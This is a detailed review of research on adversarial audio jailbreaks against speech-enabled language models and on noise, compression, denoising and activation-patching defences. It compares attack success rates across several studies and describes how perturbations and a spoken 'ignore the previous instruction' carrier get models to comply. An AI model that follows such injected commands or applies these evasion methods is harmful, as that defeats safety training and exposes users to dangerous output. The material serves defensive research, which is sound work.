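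Some of the few remaining jailbreaks probably come from errors by the judge, or from the noise itself, which occasionally led the models to answer harmful questions even without an attack. At 48 dB, the noise had about 25 to 100 times the energy of the average perturbation. At 24 dB, it had at least 6,000 times the perturbation's energy, yet the Mistral models still gave harmful answers about 2% of the time. If the perturbations were still working despite the noise, this share should have kept falling as the noise increased.

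### The cost on harmless questions

To measure how the noise affected helpfulness, the team asked the three two-stage models 100 harmless questions on tasks such as coding, maths and rewriting text. The table shows the number of helpful answers.

| Model | No noise | 60 dB | 30 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, two-stage | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| Mistral-FT | 81 | 73 | 69 |

Peri and colleagues conclude in the main text that noise "does not significantly impact the helpfulness" of their systems. In an appendix, they report a helpfulness loss of no more than 15% for models that were strong to begin with.

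The appendix claim holds if it refers to a share of the original score. At 30 dB, Mistral-FT lost 12 of its 81 helpful answers, or 14.8%, and Mistral lost 8 of 79, or 10.1%. But the claim leaves out the Flan-T5 model, which lost 12 of 42, or 28.6%, and still lost 16.7% at 60 dB.

The main-text claim is harder to defend. Across the three models, the number of helpful answers fell from 202 to 178 at 60 dB and to 170 at 30 dB. The drop at 30 dB is about one helpful answer in six, which most services would consider a serious loss.

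The paper reports no significance test, and the evidence that the falls are statistically significant is mixed. If the scores came from separate sets of 100 questions, Mistral-FT's fall from 81 to 69 would be at the usual 5% threshold, and the other two falls at 30 dB would not reach it. Since each model answered the same questions every time, a paired comparison would be more sensitive, but it would need the results for individual questions. All six scores fell, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, although the six comparisons are not independent.

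Oddly, 60 dB noise lowered the scores nearly as much as 30 dB noise, even though noise at 60 dB should hardly ever obscure a word. Faint noise might change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely, but the new answer should be better about as often as it is worse. Some of the drop may instead come from variation between runs or inconsistency in the judge. Repeating the test several times without noise would have shown how much the scores vary on their own.

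These figures give an operator little help in choosing a noise level. On jailbreaks alone, 48 dB looks attractive, but the team did not measure helpfulness at that level or at 24 dB. The harmless questions also came from the speech synthesiser that had produced the question-answering training data, so the voice was similar to those in the models' training data. Added noise might reduce helpfulness by a larger or smaller amount for people speaking in ordinary rooms through ordinary microphones.

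Mishearing could account for a few of the prevented jailbreaks, but probably not most. Helpfulness on harmless questions fell by 7 to 12 points, while the jailbreak rate fell by more than 80. If noise had prevented jailbreaks mainly by making speech unintelligible, helpfulness should have fallen by a similar amount. The paper does not report the number of relevant refusals under noise, which would have settled the question.

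Five of the researchers behind *SpeechGuard* later took a less favourable view of the defence's side effects. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025), they and their co-authors wrote that defences which process the input, including the one in *SpeechGuard*, can make a system less useful. They had a reason to stress the drawbacks, since they were proposing a training method as an alternative, but the helpfulness table supports them.

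### Errors in judging, and old models

Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may disagree with people, but they expect the margin of error to be minor. Later checks of similar judges suggest it is larger. Alexos and colleagues compared a language-model judge with human labels on 100 answers and found that it caught only 65% of the unsafe ones. If Claude 2.1 missed the same share under noise, the highest defended rate in the table, 8.1%, would really be about 12%.

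Judges make mistakes in both directions. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked a GPT-4o-mini judge against one human annotator on 120 answers from Qwen2-Audio under attack. The judge missed 13 of the 99 answers that the annotator considered jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 21. That is a false-alarm rate of 9.5%, though with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 29%. An error rate of about 9.5% is at least as large as every jailbreak rate that *SpeechGuard* reports with a defence. The jailbreaks it still counts could therefore be mostly false alarms, or the judge could have missed a similar number.

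Errors of either kind are far too small to account for the whole fall from 90% to 5%. However, false alarms may have inflated the initial 90%. The same judge presumably decided when each attack had succeeded, so it had up to 100 chances per recording to end the search by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, it would produce at least one false jailbreak within twenty steps on about a third of recordings.

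Answers at neighbouring steps resemble each other, so the real share would be lower, and the gibberish filter would remove some of the errors. All five jailbroken answers that the paper prints begin to supply what the speaker asked for. Still, an answer that the judge had flagged by mistake would probably be judged safe the second time, whether or not the noise helped. A fair comparison would regenerate the attacked answers without noise and judge them again.

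The models are now dated. Mistral-7B was a capable small model in 2023, but much stronger systems have since replaced it, and Flan-T5-XL was already weak at general questions when the team tested it. Newer models have different encoders and more safety training, and either could change how much noise they tolerate and how much margin an attack needs.

No one outside Amazon can repeat the experiment exactly, because the team released neither the models nor the training data, citing the risk of misuse. It was considering releasing the test recordings. A year later, Alexos and colleagues still knew of no public collection of jailbreak questions read by people. Other researchers have had to test the defence on different models, with their own recordings and attacks.

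## Louder noise on Qwen2-Audio, compared with denoising and activation patching

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) tested noise on Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct, a model Alibaba released in 2024 that anyone can download. They used noise as a baseline for their own defence, activation patching. Their noise was much louder than any Peri and colleagues had tried. It stopped nearly all the attacks but made the model noticeably worse at understanding speech.

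### An attack on two open models

The team took 246 harmful requests from AdvBench, a collection that many jailbreak studies use. The requests covered eight categories, including drugs, firearms and hacking. Speech synthesisers converted each request to audio in one male and two female voices. For every recording, the attack used up to 1,000 gradient steps to search for a perturbation that would make the model start its answer by agreeing.

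Before the attack, Qwen2-Audio and a second model, LLaMA-Omni, refused every spoken request. After it, the average jailbreak rate was 79.5% for Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% for LLaMA-Omni. Rates on Qwen2-Audio ranged from 76.0% to 82.1% depending on the voice. Reaching an 80% success rate took 600 to 800 steps on Qwen2-Audio, far more than the few dozen that were usually enough in *SpeechGuard*. Qwen2-Audio is built on a text model that also refused every request in writing, so its refusals were probably harder to get around.

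The jailbreak rates come from string matching. An answer counts as a jailbreak if it contains at least one of ten agreeable phrases, such as "Sure" or "Here", and none of eight phrases that suggest a refusal, such as "I cannot". This rule can overstate the attack's success. One of the three Qwen2-Audio jailbreaks printed in the paper answers a request for a book promoting illegal drugs with a summary of *The Great Gatsby*, and adds that the novel's treatment of substance abuse is problematic. The rule can also overstate a defence's success, because a completely nonsensical answer usually contains no agreeable phrase and so counts as safe.

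### Results at three noise levels

The team tested the defence only on Qwen2-Audio. They describe the noise by a number ε, written as a fraction of 255 by analogy with the brightness levels of a digital image.

| Noise setting | Defence success rate | Chat score | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| 5/255 | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
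| 15/255 | 98.6% | 5.47 | 15.56% | 40.64% |
| 25/255 | 95.9% | 5.25 | 27.88% | 58.10% |

The 20.5% in the first row is the share of attacks that failed without any defence. Subtracting each figure from 100 gives the jailbreak rate, which fell from 79.5% to 2.4%, 1.4% and 4.1%. The last three rates correspond to roughly 17, 10 and 30 jailbreaks in 738 recordings (246 requests in three voices).

The step from 5/255 to 15/255 therefore prevented only a handful of extra jailbreaks. The rise from 10 jailbreaks to 30 at 25/255, on the same set of recordings, is harder to put down to chance. The noise alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because Qwen2-Audio still refused every request when the team added random noise at 25/255 to unattacked recordings. So some trace of the perturbation probably survived even the loudest noise, though it's unclear why more attacks succeeded at 25/255 than at 15/255.

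The other columns measure ordinary use. The chat score is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 10, of the model's answers to open-ended questions about speech, music and other sounds. The team used a tenth of the questions in a benchmark of over 2,000. The word error rates come from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings with one test set of clear recordings and another of more difficult ones.

Even the quietest noise nearly tripled the error rate on the clear recordings and quadrupled it on the difficult ones, where the model got more than one word in five wrong. People speaking to a voice assistant in a kitchen or a car probably sound more like the difficult recordings.

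Noise also reduced accuracy on emotion recognition. The undefended model sorted lines of dialogue into seven emotions with 27.4% accuracy, and noise lowered this to 24.7%, 19.5% and 15.6%. Random guessing would give 14.3%. A version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training started at 54.6% and lost only 4.7 points at the loudest setting.

Mishearing can explain only a small part of the defence's success at 5/255, where the jailbreak rate fell by 77 points while the error rate on clear speech rose by less than 5. The team also ran a separate recogniser, Whisper-large-v3, on unattacked recordings of the harmful requests with noise added. At 25/255 it got between 0.3% and 4.0% of the words wrong, depending on the category. Qwen2-Audio's own audio encoder is a version of Whisper, so the words of most requests were probably still available to it. But Qwen2-Audio itself made far more mistakes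 than that on audiobooks at 25/255, so mishearing may well have contributed at the louder levels.

### Converting the noise to decibels

Djanibekov and colleagues give no SNR, so it has to be estimated to compare these results with those of *SpeechGuard*. They also don't define the noise precisely, calling the defence white noise but describing the random noise in the test on unattacked recordings as uniformly distributed. If the defence used the same kind, each noise sample was equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, and the noise's RMS amplitude was ε/√3.

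For speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, the level assumed in earlier examples, the estimate for the quietest setting is:

SNR = 20 × log10 (0.05 / (0.0196 / √3)) ≈ 13 dB

The table puts both studies on this scale.

| Noise | RMS amplitude | SNR |
|---|---|---|
| *SpeechGuard*, quietest | 0.00005 | 60 dB |
| *SpeechGuard*, loudest | 0.0032 | 24 dB |
| *SPIRIT*, 5/255 | 0.011 | about 13 dB |
| *SPIRIT*, 15/255 | 0.034 | about 3 dB |
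| *SPIRIT*, 25/255 | 0.057 | about −1 dB |

The quietest noise in *SPIRIT* had about 13 times the energy of *SpeechGuard*'s loudest noise and about 50,000 times the energy of *SpeechGuard*'s quietest. At 25/255, the noise had more energy than the speech.

These estimates could easily be wrong by several decibels. If the noise was Gaussian and ε was its standard deviation, all three *SPIRIT* figures would be about 5 dB lower. If the speech had twice the assumed amplitude, they would be 6 dB higher. Whisper's results suggest that the harmful requests were louder than assumed, since it would be unlikely to get about 99% of words right if the noise was louder than the speech. But to bring the 5/255 setting up to 24 dB, the speech would need an RMS amplitude of about 0.18, which is very loud for a format in which no sample can exceed 1. *SPIRIT* therefore probably used louder noise relative to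 the speech than the other study did, though the size of the difference is uncertain.

The two studies also set their noise differently. Peri and colleagues scaled it to each recording, whereas the other study used a fixed ε, which adds the same amount of noise to every recording. With a fixed ε, a speaker 6 dB quieter than average gets an SNR of 7 dB instead of 13 dB. This may have added to the errors on LibriSpeech, where recordings vary in loudness. An operator could avoid the problem by measuring each recording's loudness and scaling the noise to match.

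Djanibekov and colleagues did not test the defence with quieter noise. On the same assumptions, the 24 dB noise in *SpeechGuard* corresponds to an ε of about 1.4/255. They did try 1/255, or about 27 dB, when measuring how well Whisper transcribed unattacked requests, and Whisper got only about 0.3% of the words wrong. If noise at that level also stopped most attacks, it would be a much better choice than any of the three settings in the defence test. The success rate is already close to its ceiling at 5/255, so quieter noise was worth testing.

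### Was the attack louder too?

The perturbations were probably louder too, which would justify louder noise. The attack could change each sample by up to 0.05. A perturbation at that limit throughout a recording would have as much energy as the assumed speech, for an SPR of 0 dB. The average SPR in *SpeechGuard* was between 62 and 68 dB.

The actual perturbations were probably quieter than the limit allows, but they were very unlikely to be as quiet as those in *SpeechGuard*. The paper also gives an attack setting of 0.001, which appears to be the size of one gradient step. If so, a perturbation would have an SPR of about 34 dB after the first step, and most attacks on Qwen2-Audio needed hundreds of steps.

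Djanibekov and colleagues describe the perturbations as imperceptible. However, Whisper got 6.0% to 16.7% of the words wrong in the attacked recordings, depending on the category, compared with 5.9% to 21.0% when the team instead added random noise at 50/255. Some of the mistakes were in the most sensitive words, and in one case "bomb" became "van". This comparison makes the perturbations look louder than they were, because the attack was calculated through a Whisper encoder and should confuse Whisper more than random noise of equal energy. Still, a perturbation that disrupts a strong recogniser this much may be noticeable to listeners.

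Without the actual SPR, we can't tell whether the noise was stronger than the perturbation, or by how much. Noise at 5/255 would have about 130 times the energy of a perturbation after one step, but only a twentieth of that of a perturbation at the limit.

An attack step of 0.001 in a five-second clip has a length of about 0.28, so an attack that stopped at its first success could still end up well past the boundary between refusing and answering. Noise at 5/255 typically moves the recording only about 0.011 along the gradient. If the boundary were flat, as in a linear model, the noise should have reversed few attacks. It stopped about 97% of those that had worked, which is further evidence against a flat boundary.

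### Denoising and activation patching

The team's second baseline was a denoiser, which tries to remove the perturbation instead of adding noise to it. It uses spectral gating, which estimates the background noise in each frequency band and turns down any sound below a threshold.

Their own method, activation patching, works inside the model. An activation is the number that a single artificial neuron outputs while the model processes an input. The method has four steps:

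1. Compare activations on attacked and clean versions of the same recordings, and rank the neurons by how much the attack changes them.
2. Select the top few per cent, either in the audio encoder or in the language model.
3. For each new recording, make a denoised copy and run the model on it to obtain substitute activations.
4. Run the model on the original recording, but replace the activations of the selected neurons with those from the denoised copy.

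Activation patching leaves the recording unchanged, and most of the model still uses it. This should preserve details that a denoiser removes, while blocking the neurons through which the attack has most of its effect.

| Defence | Defence success rate | Chat score | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% | 5.25% |
| Noise at 5/255 | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% | 21.30% |
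| Denoiser | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% | 6.80% |
| Patching, 10% of audio encoder | 99.86% | 6.41 | 2.86% | 6.27% |
| Patching, 5% of language model | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% | 5.89% |
| Patching, 20% of language model | 99.05% | 6.83 | 3.66% | 6.69% |

In the table, the denoiser does better than noise in every column, and by a large margin on difficult speech. Noise did better on one measure not in the table, emotion recognition in the version of Qwen2-Audio without instruction training, where it scored 53.2% and the denoiser 49.9%. Activation patching in the language model kept the chat score at its original level. The increase from 6.77 to 6.83 is too small to mean much with about 200 questions.

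The success rates for patching can't be compared with the others, because Djanibekov and colleagues took the substitute activations from the clean recording, before the attack, instead of from a denoised copy. They say they did this to separate the effect of patching from the quality of the denoiser. But an operator never has the clean recording. The model refused every request on clean audio, so the substitute activations came from runs in which it already refused, which helps the defence. For the chat scores and word error rates, the team used a denoiser, as an operator would.

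The 99.05% and the 6.83 therefore describe two different systems. MBZUAI's *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article about the research on the university's website, presents the two figures together as a trade-off available to an operator, without mentioning the clean audio. Patching from denoised copies might do nearly as well, since the denoiser alone stopped 99.2% of attacks, but this is an untested guess.

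The denoiser's figure may not hold for other attacks either. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) also tested spectral gating, against perturbations that forced a model to produce a chosen output. When the model received the audio as a digital file, 70% of the attacks still succeeded against full-strength denoising, and weaker settings did not work as a defence. When the researchers played the audio aloud and recorded it on a phone, full-strength denoising stopped every attack. Although they had not optimised their perturbations to survive denoising, they had optimised them to survive some other changes to the audio, which may explain why the perturbations were harder to remove than those in *SPIRIT*.

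String matching makes all the success rates in the table less reliable, and another of the team's experiments shows how misleading they can be. Adding 1 to the activations of the most sensitive 0.1% of neurons in the audio encoder gave a defence success rate of 99.7%, higher than noise or the denoiser. It also raised the word error rate on clean speech to 85.9%, so the model could hardly transcribe anything. The chat score was 5.97, practically the same as with noise at 5/255, which suggests that the chat score also misses a good deal of damage. The team acknowledge that broken answers inflate the success rate for this method. Such answers could also inflate the rate for noise, particularly at the louder settings.

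Adding noise is the fastest of the three defences and takes almost no time. A denoiser used alone needs one run of the model, plus its own processing. According to MBZUAI, patching takes about three times the normal inference time, including the denoising.

### Similar noise on four open models

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a useful check in *ALMGuard* because they used noise of nearly the same loudness and judged answers with a language model trained for the purpose. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to synthetic recordings of 520 AdvBench requests, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of about 14 dB for speech at the assumed level. They tested this defence on Qwen2-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Lyra-Base and Qwen2.5-Omni.

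The noise was one of several baselines. Two others also process the audio. Smoothing replaces each sample with a local average, and downsampling reduces the sampling rate from 16,000 to 14,000 samples a second and then restores it. Two more add text to the model's prompt, either a reminder to behave responsibly or two examples of refused requests.

Jin and colleagues' own defence, ALMGuard, also adds a signal to every recording, but the signal is fixed. They optimise it to make the model refuse, much as an attacker optimises a perturbation to make the model comply. They add it to the mel spectrogram, usually in only 48 of 128 frequency bands, chosen because changes there affect refusals a lot and transcription very little.

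One of the six attacks, AdvWave-P, spreads an optimised perturbation over the whole request, as the attacks in *SpeechGuard* and *SPIRIT* do. The table gives AdvWave-P's jailbreak rates in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Noise | Smoothing | Downsampling | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 80.8 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 34.8 | 11.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 79.0 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 53.5 | 3.5 |
| Lyra-Base | 83.8 | 16.2 | 54.6 | 65.0 | 16.2 |
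| Qwen2.5-Omni | 30.4 | 5.2 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 0.0 |

On three of the four models, noise prevented more than four fifths of the jailbreaks and clearly beat the other two audio-processing methods. It did nearly as well as ALMGuard on Qwen2-Audio and equally well on Lyra-Base, although Jin and colleagues write that ALMGuard had a lower jailbreak rate than every baseline on every model. ALMGuard also had the advantage of being optimised on examples of this attack, while the noise needed no training.

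LLaMA-Omni is the exception. More than half of the attacks still worked after adding noise, and almost exactly the same share worked after smoothing or downsampling. Three such different treatments would probably not give such similar results if the remaining jailbreaks depended on the fine detail of the perturbation. The *SPIRIT* result for noise on Qwen2-Audio would have been a poor predictor of the result on LLaMA-Omni, the other model that Djanibekov and colleagues attacked.

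Even on Qwen2-Audio, the two studies report different jailbreak rates after noise is added. At almost the same estimated SNR, the remaining rate was 2.4% in *SPIRIT* and 13.6% in *ALMGuard*. Differences in the judges and in the rule for stopping an attack could each explain part of the gap. *ALMGuard* continued each attack until the loss fell below 0.1 or the search ran out of steps. If the loss is averaged over the tokens of the target opening, as is usual, a value of 0.1 means that the model gives each token a probability of about 90%. Such an attack should be harder to disrupt with noise than one that stops as soon as the model first complies. A louder attack is a less likely explanation, because *ALMGuard* set a lower limit on the change to each audio sample, at 0.03.

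Averaged over all six attacks and all four models, noise lowered the jailbreak rate from 41.6% to 25.4%. The examples of refused requests lowered it to 21.6%, and ALMGuard lowered it to 14.6%. Noise did worse on this average mainly because it barely affected two of the attacks, which were persuasive or cleverly framed requests read aloud.

The side effects also varied. On 500 LibriSpeech recordings, noise raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate from 6.9% to 12.1% and Lyra-Base's from 9.0% to 11.0%. The Qwen2-Audio result fits reasonably well with *SPIRIT*'s. The reminder raised Qwen2-Audio's error rate much more, to 33.1%, and Jin and colleagues suspect that it made the model refuse ordinary transcription requests.

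They also had DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rate answers to 800 questions from the benchmark used for the chat scores above, again from 1 to 10.

| Model | No defence | Noise | ALMGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.25 | 5.65 | 5.69 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 4.95 | 4.67 | 4.68 |
| Lyra-Base | 2.81 | 2.86 | 2.96 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.26 | 7.27 | 6.02 |

Jin and colleagues call ALMGuard's loss of 0.56 points on Qwen2-Audio negligible, and by that standard the 0.60 points lost to noise are nearly negligible too. The most encouraging result for noise is in the last row, for Qwen2.5-Omni, the newest and most capable of the four models. Noise cut the AdvWave-P rate by five sixths without lowering the model's score. ALMGuard stopped all of these attacks but lowered the score by more than a point, partly because the researchers had to apply the signal to all 128 bands on this model. Better models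 may tolerate noise better, though one model is weak evidence for that.

Newer studies have added little to this comparison. *AEGIS* (2026) compares a new defence with several baselines on Qwen2-Audio, including ALMGuard, a Whisper-based preprocessing step and a cautionary prompt, but does not list noise among them. *GRM* (2026) does test Gaussian noise and reports a much weaker effect. Noise only marginally reduced the jailbreak rate of the paper's own attack, which concentrates a small optimised perturbation in selected frequency bands.

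## Which attacks survive added noise

At about 14 dB, noise stopped most of the optimised perturbations on three of the four models that Jin and colleagues tested, but it hardly affected persuasive requests read aloud. A very faint perturbation works only if tens of thousands of samples keep almost exactly the right values. A louder perturbation, or one computed to work on many recordings, can still work with less precision. A persuasive request works as long as the model can make out the words, which is also all an honest question requires. Noise should therefore be most effective against faint perturbations and least effective against persuasive wording.

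### Noise scaled to the attack

Most tests set the noise level relative to the speech. *Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) sets it relative to the attack's perturbation, which shows more directly how much noise the perturbation can withstand.

Their attack is a denial-of-service attack, not a jailbreak. The speaker asks something ordinary, and the perturbation keeps the model from ending its answer. The attacked answers had much the same content as normal ones, but with long stretches of near-silence that used up the operator's computing time. The attacker computes the perturbation much as for a jailbreak, so the effect of noise on this attack is informative about jailbreaks too.

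The team attacked the open models LFM2.5-Audio, Fun-Audio-Chat and Qwen2-Audio. The perturbation could change each sample by at most 0.0001, which gives an SPR of at least 54 dB for speech with an RMS amplitude of 0.05, as assumed in earlier examples. An attack counted as successful if the answer ran to the limit of 1,024 tokens, about five times the normal length. Attacks succeeded on 87% of recordings for LFM2.5-Audio, 84% for Fun-Audio-Chat and 83% for Qwen2-Audio.

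Cheng and colleagues then added random noise whose largest value was a chosen multiple of the 0.0001 limit on the perturbation. The attack still worked with small amounts of noise. Once the noise was comparable in size to the perturbation, its success gradually fell, starting at a different multiple on each model. They point out that the finished perturbation can be smaller than the limit. On a model where it is much smaller, less noise is enough to match it.

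If the noise was uniform and its maximum amplitude equalled the limit, its SNR would be about 59 dB for the same speech. The quietest noise in *SpeechGuard* was close to that level, and it stopped most of the attacks in that study. Noise at an SNR of 30 dB would have at least 250 times the energy of these perturbations.

In a linear model, noise with the same energy as a perturbation hardly changes the attacker's loss. An attack that weakens at this noise level must have very little margin, and this attack's design suggests two reasons. First, the search stops as soon as the answer reaches the token limit, much as the *SpeechGuard* search stopped at the first harmful answer. Second, the perturbation has to prevent the model from ending its answer at any of several hundred steps. If noise gave the model a 0.1% chance of stopping at each of 800 extra steps, independently, more than half of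 the attacks would fail.

A jailbreak usually has to control only the opening of an answer, so it may tolerate more noise relative to its size. The exact point where this attack faded is therefore a poor guide to when jailbreaks would fade. The fading doesn't seem to happen because noise shortens answers in general. In a control test on LFM2.5-Audio, answers averaged 206 tokens with unoptimised random noise and 198 with clean audio.

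### Louder perturbations and two kinds of attacker

Chen and colleagues tested their own attack against white Gaussian noise, MP3 compression and AAC compression. The attack has two settings. In one, the attacker supplies the whole recording and wants a harmful answer, as in *SpeechGuard*. In the other, the attacker can only play a sound after the victim has finished speaking.

When the attacker supplied the whole recording, noise lowered the success rate more than either kind of compression did, but more than 20% of requests still got a harmful answer. When the attacker only added a sound at the end, the success rate stayed above 90%.

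The 20% isn't directly comparable with the 3% to 8% that remained at the quietest noise level in *SpeechGuard*, because the two studies count differently. Chen and colleagues tried each attacked request ten times, because some models vary their answers, and this figure counts a request as jailbroken if any attempt worked. A rate of 20% over ten attempts would mean 2.2% per attempt if every request were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, but 20% per attempt if the same fifth of requests worked every time.

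Without a defence, 53.6% of attack attempts on LLaMA-Omni succeeded, and the same share of requests succeeded at least once, so a request that worked once worked every time. On Mini-Omni, 40.3% of attempts succeeded, but 70.0% of requests succeeded at least once.

The ten-attempt count is a strict but realistic test of the defence, since an attacker who controls the recording can send it again and get another chance each time new noise is drawn. Without noise, at least 46% of requests succeeded by this count on each of the eight directly attacked models, so noise may have removed from about half to nearly four fifths of the jailbreaks, depending on the model.

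Lenient judging probably doesn't explain why some attacks still succeeded despite the added noise. The judge was a language model trained to recognise jailbreaks, with instructions not to count vague or very short answers as successes. Chen and colleagues chose it partly because it seldom counts answers that start by agreeing to the request but contain nothing harmful.

A more likely reason is that these perturbations could grow larger. The team set no limit on the size of a perturbation computed for a single request. The published search also runs for a fixed 500 steps instead of stopping at the first success, so a perturbation can end up well past the boundary between refusing and answering. The *SpeechGuard* perturbations were faint and barely successful, which made them unusually easy for noise to disrupt.

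Even so, the attack also worked when the request was easy to understand. When the attacker did not try to disguise the words, Whisper transcribed the attacked recordings with almost no errors. A perturbation can evidently be strong enough to resist disruption and still leave the speech clear.

The result above 90% measures how often the attacker hijacked a conversation, not how often a jailbreak worked. The victim asked a harmless question, and the attack succeeded if the model's reply began with one fixed sentence, a rude refusal to answer. In another test, the same method made Qwen-Audio produce more harmful sentences, which encouraged self-harm, incited violence or gave false medical advice. At least 88% of attempts worked for every target sentence in that test.

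#### Did the spoken command do the work?

Chen and colleagues suggest that the added sound survived noise partly because some of the carrier audio, the recording to which the attacker adds the perturbation, already worked without a perturbation. The most direct carrier is a voice telling the model to ignore the previous instruction and reply with the rude sentence. Noise would not remove that command, just as it would not remove the user's question.

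An experiment with other defences shows that the carrier matters. The team gave Qwen2-Audio either a written reminder to behave responsibly or written examples of refused requests. The table shows the percentage of attempts that still produced the rude sentence.

| Carrier added after the user's words | No defence | Reminder | Examples of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken command | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
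| Spoken command at double speed | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Harmless speech | 100.0 | 24.4 | 8.6 |
| Sound effects | 100.0 | 49.7 | 28.7 |
| Music | 100.0 | 39.1 | 22.9 |

Neither defence had any effect when the carrier was a spoken command. When the carrier was music or harmless speech, the perturbation had to supply the instruction by itself, and both defences stopped at least half of the attempts. This supports the idea that the words of the command help the attack survive, but it doesn't show that the words alone are enough.

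Other results suggest that they often aren't. In a printed example with OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o-Audio, the unperturbed command failed and the model correctly answered that the solar system has one star, but the perturbed command succeeded. Speeding up the attack audio from double to triple speed raised Whisper's word error rate from 10% to 103%. Whisper could no longer recover the command, yet every attempt still worked.

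The carrier probably explains why some of the attacks survived noise, and the perturbation explains why others did. The attacker's goal may also have made the attacks easier, because safety training discourages a model from giving instructions for fraud much more strongly than from saying a sentence containing nothing worse than a swear word. Without a defence, nearly 100% of these attacks worked on each model, which suggests that they succeeded by a wider margin than attacks meant to get a harmful answer.

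A control experiment would help to separate these explanations by adding noise to the carriers without their perturbations and counting how often the model still obeys. The comparison would be most useful for the spoken command and for music, because only the spoken command contains an instruction that a listener could understand.

### Compression compared with noise

Lossy compression, such as MP3 or AAC, discards detail that people are unlikely to hear. An encoder splits the sound into frequency bands and stores each one with limited precision, allowing larger errors where louder sounds will mask them. These errors affect a perturbation like added noise, but their level follows the speech. They are strongest during loud syllables and weak in the pauses, whereas white noise has the same average energy throughout.

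Two studies tried compression. Cheng and colleagues found that MP3 compression can weaken their denial-of-service attack, and they list this as a limitation of the attack. Chen and colleagues found compression a less effective defence than noise when the attacker supplied the whole recording.

The size of the perturbation could explain the difference. A change of at most 0.0001 per sample may be smaller than the rounding errors that MP3 introduces, while a perturbation with no size limit could easily be larger. Cheng and colleagues also added their perturbation only where somebody was speaking, which is where MP3 errors are largest. Neither study compared the treatments at the same level of distortion, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

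Compression may become more useful if attackers try harder to hide their perturbations. Chen and colleagues suggest that a future version of their attack could keep the perturbation quiet enough for louder sounds to mask it. Lossy encoders use models of the same masking effect to decide what to discard, so a perturbation hidden this way should lose much of its signal in compression, though one that is only just quiet enough to be masked might survive at a high bit rate.

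For an operator, the advantage of compression is that the audio still sounds close to normal speech. But Cheng and colleagues warn that treatments of this kind add processing time and may lower speech quality, and audio that sounds fine to a person may still give a model trouble. The same encoder with the same settings also produces the same output from a recording every time, so an attacker who knows the settings can check in advance whether an attack survives, a kind of check that random noise doesn't allow.

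### Re-recording, filtering and denoising

Some treatments disrupt perturbations in ways that noise doesn't. For example, when a loudspeaker plays a recording in a room, the microphone picks up the direct sound along with many delayed, weaker echoes, which mix each part of the perturbation with earlier parts. Noise is added on top of the perturbation without changing it.

Echoes can weaken an attack much more than noise does. When the attacker plays a sound after the user's words, Chen and colleagues found that perturbations computed without accounting for echoes never worked over the air, even with no limit on their size. Perturbations computed with simulated echoes worked 70% of the time. With added noise, success stayed above 90%, but the comparison is rough because the tests may have used different models or carriers. Still, it suggests that a large perturbation can survive noise and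 fail after a modest change to the shape of the waveform.

This result also suggests that the spoken command doesn't fully explain why attacks survive noise. If the command worked by itself, it should have worked over a loudspeaker at least occasionally, unless the carrier in that test was not a command.

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, tested how other kinds of damage affect universal audio jailbreaks, which are recordings computed to work with many requests. They attacked SALMONN, an open model that accepts audio and text together, by pairing a harmful text request with the recording. They optimised the recording to make the model produce a set of 66 derogatory sentences, without targeting any particular request.

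The team applied four treatments to nine finished jailbreaks: silencing short sections, filtering out the highest and lowest frequencies, running a denoiser, and playing the recording aloud and capturing it on an iPhone. They did not add noise in this test. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a toxic answer, for five of the nine jailbreaks and for the average of all nine.

| Jailbreak recording | Untreated | Sections silenced | Filtered | Denoised | Re-recorded |
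|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music, no size limit | 40.0 | 26.7 | 43.3 | 11.7 | 15.0 |
| Music, changes up to 0.001 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Spoken question, changes up to 0.001 | 56.7 | 31.7 | 51.7 | 28.3 | 13.3 |
| One-second snippet before music | 25.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
| One-second snippet before the question | 23.3 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 10.0 |
| Average of all nine | 30.0 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 20.6 | 12.8 |

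Re-recording lowered the average attack success rate the most, by 17.2 points. Denoising lowered it by 9.4 points, and filtering made no clear difference. None of the treatments reliably stopped the attacks, but success rates were already fairly low without treatment.

Each of the last two individual jailbreaks is a short burst of sound that the team optimised at the start of four recordings and then tested at the start of a fifth. Denoising did not reduce their success rates, but it lowered those of the other seven by about 13 points on average. A burst that works with a new recording can't depend very precisely on the audio around it, which may also make it less sensitive to other disturbances, such as added noise. The *SpeechGuard* perturbations, by contrast, rarely worked on another question, and very faint noise stopped most of them.

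That contrast suggests that universal perturbations should survive added noise better than perturbations made for one recording, but the evidence is thin. The success rates appear to come from 60 requests each, so chance alone could move a rate of 30% by about 12 points in either direction. The test includes only two universal perturbations, and a denoiser changes audio differently from added noise. Gupta and colleagues also found that unoptimised random noise occasionally jailbroke SALMONN, so some of the successes after treatment may not depend on the perturbation.

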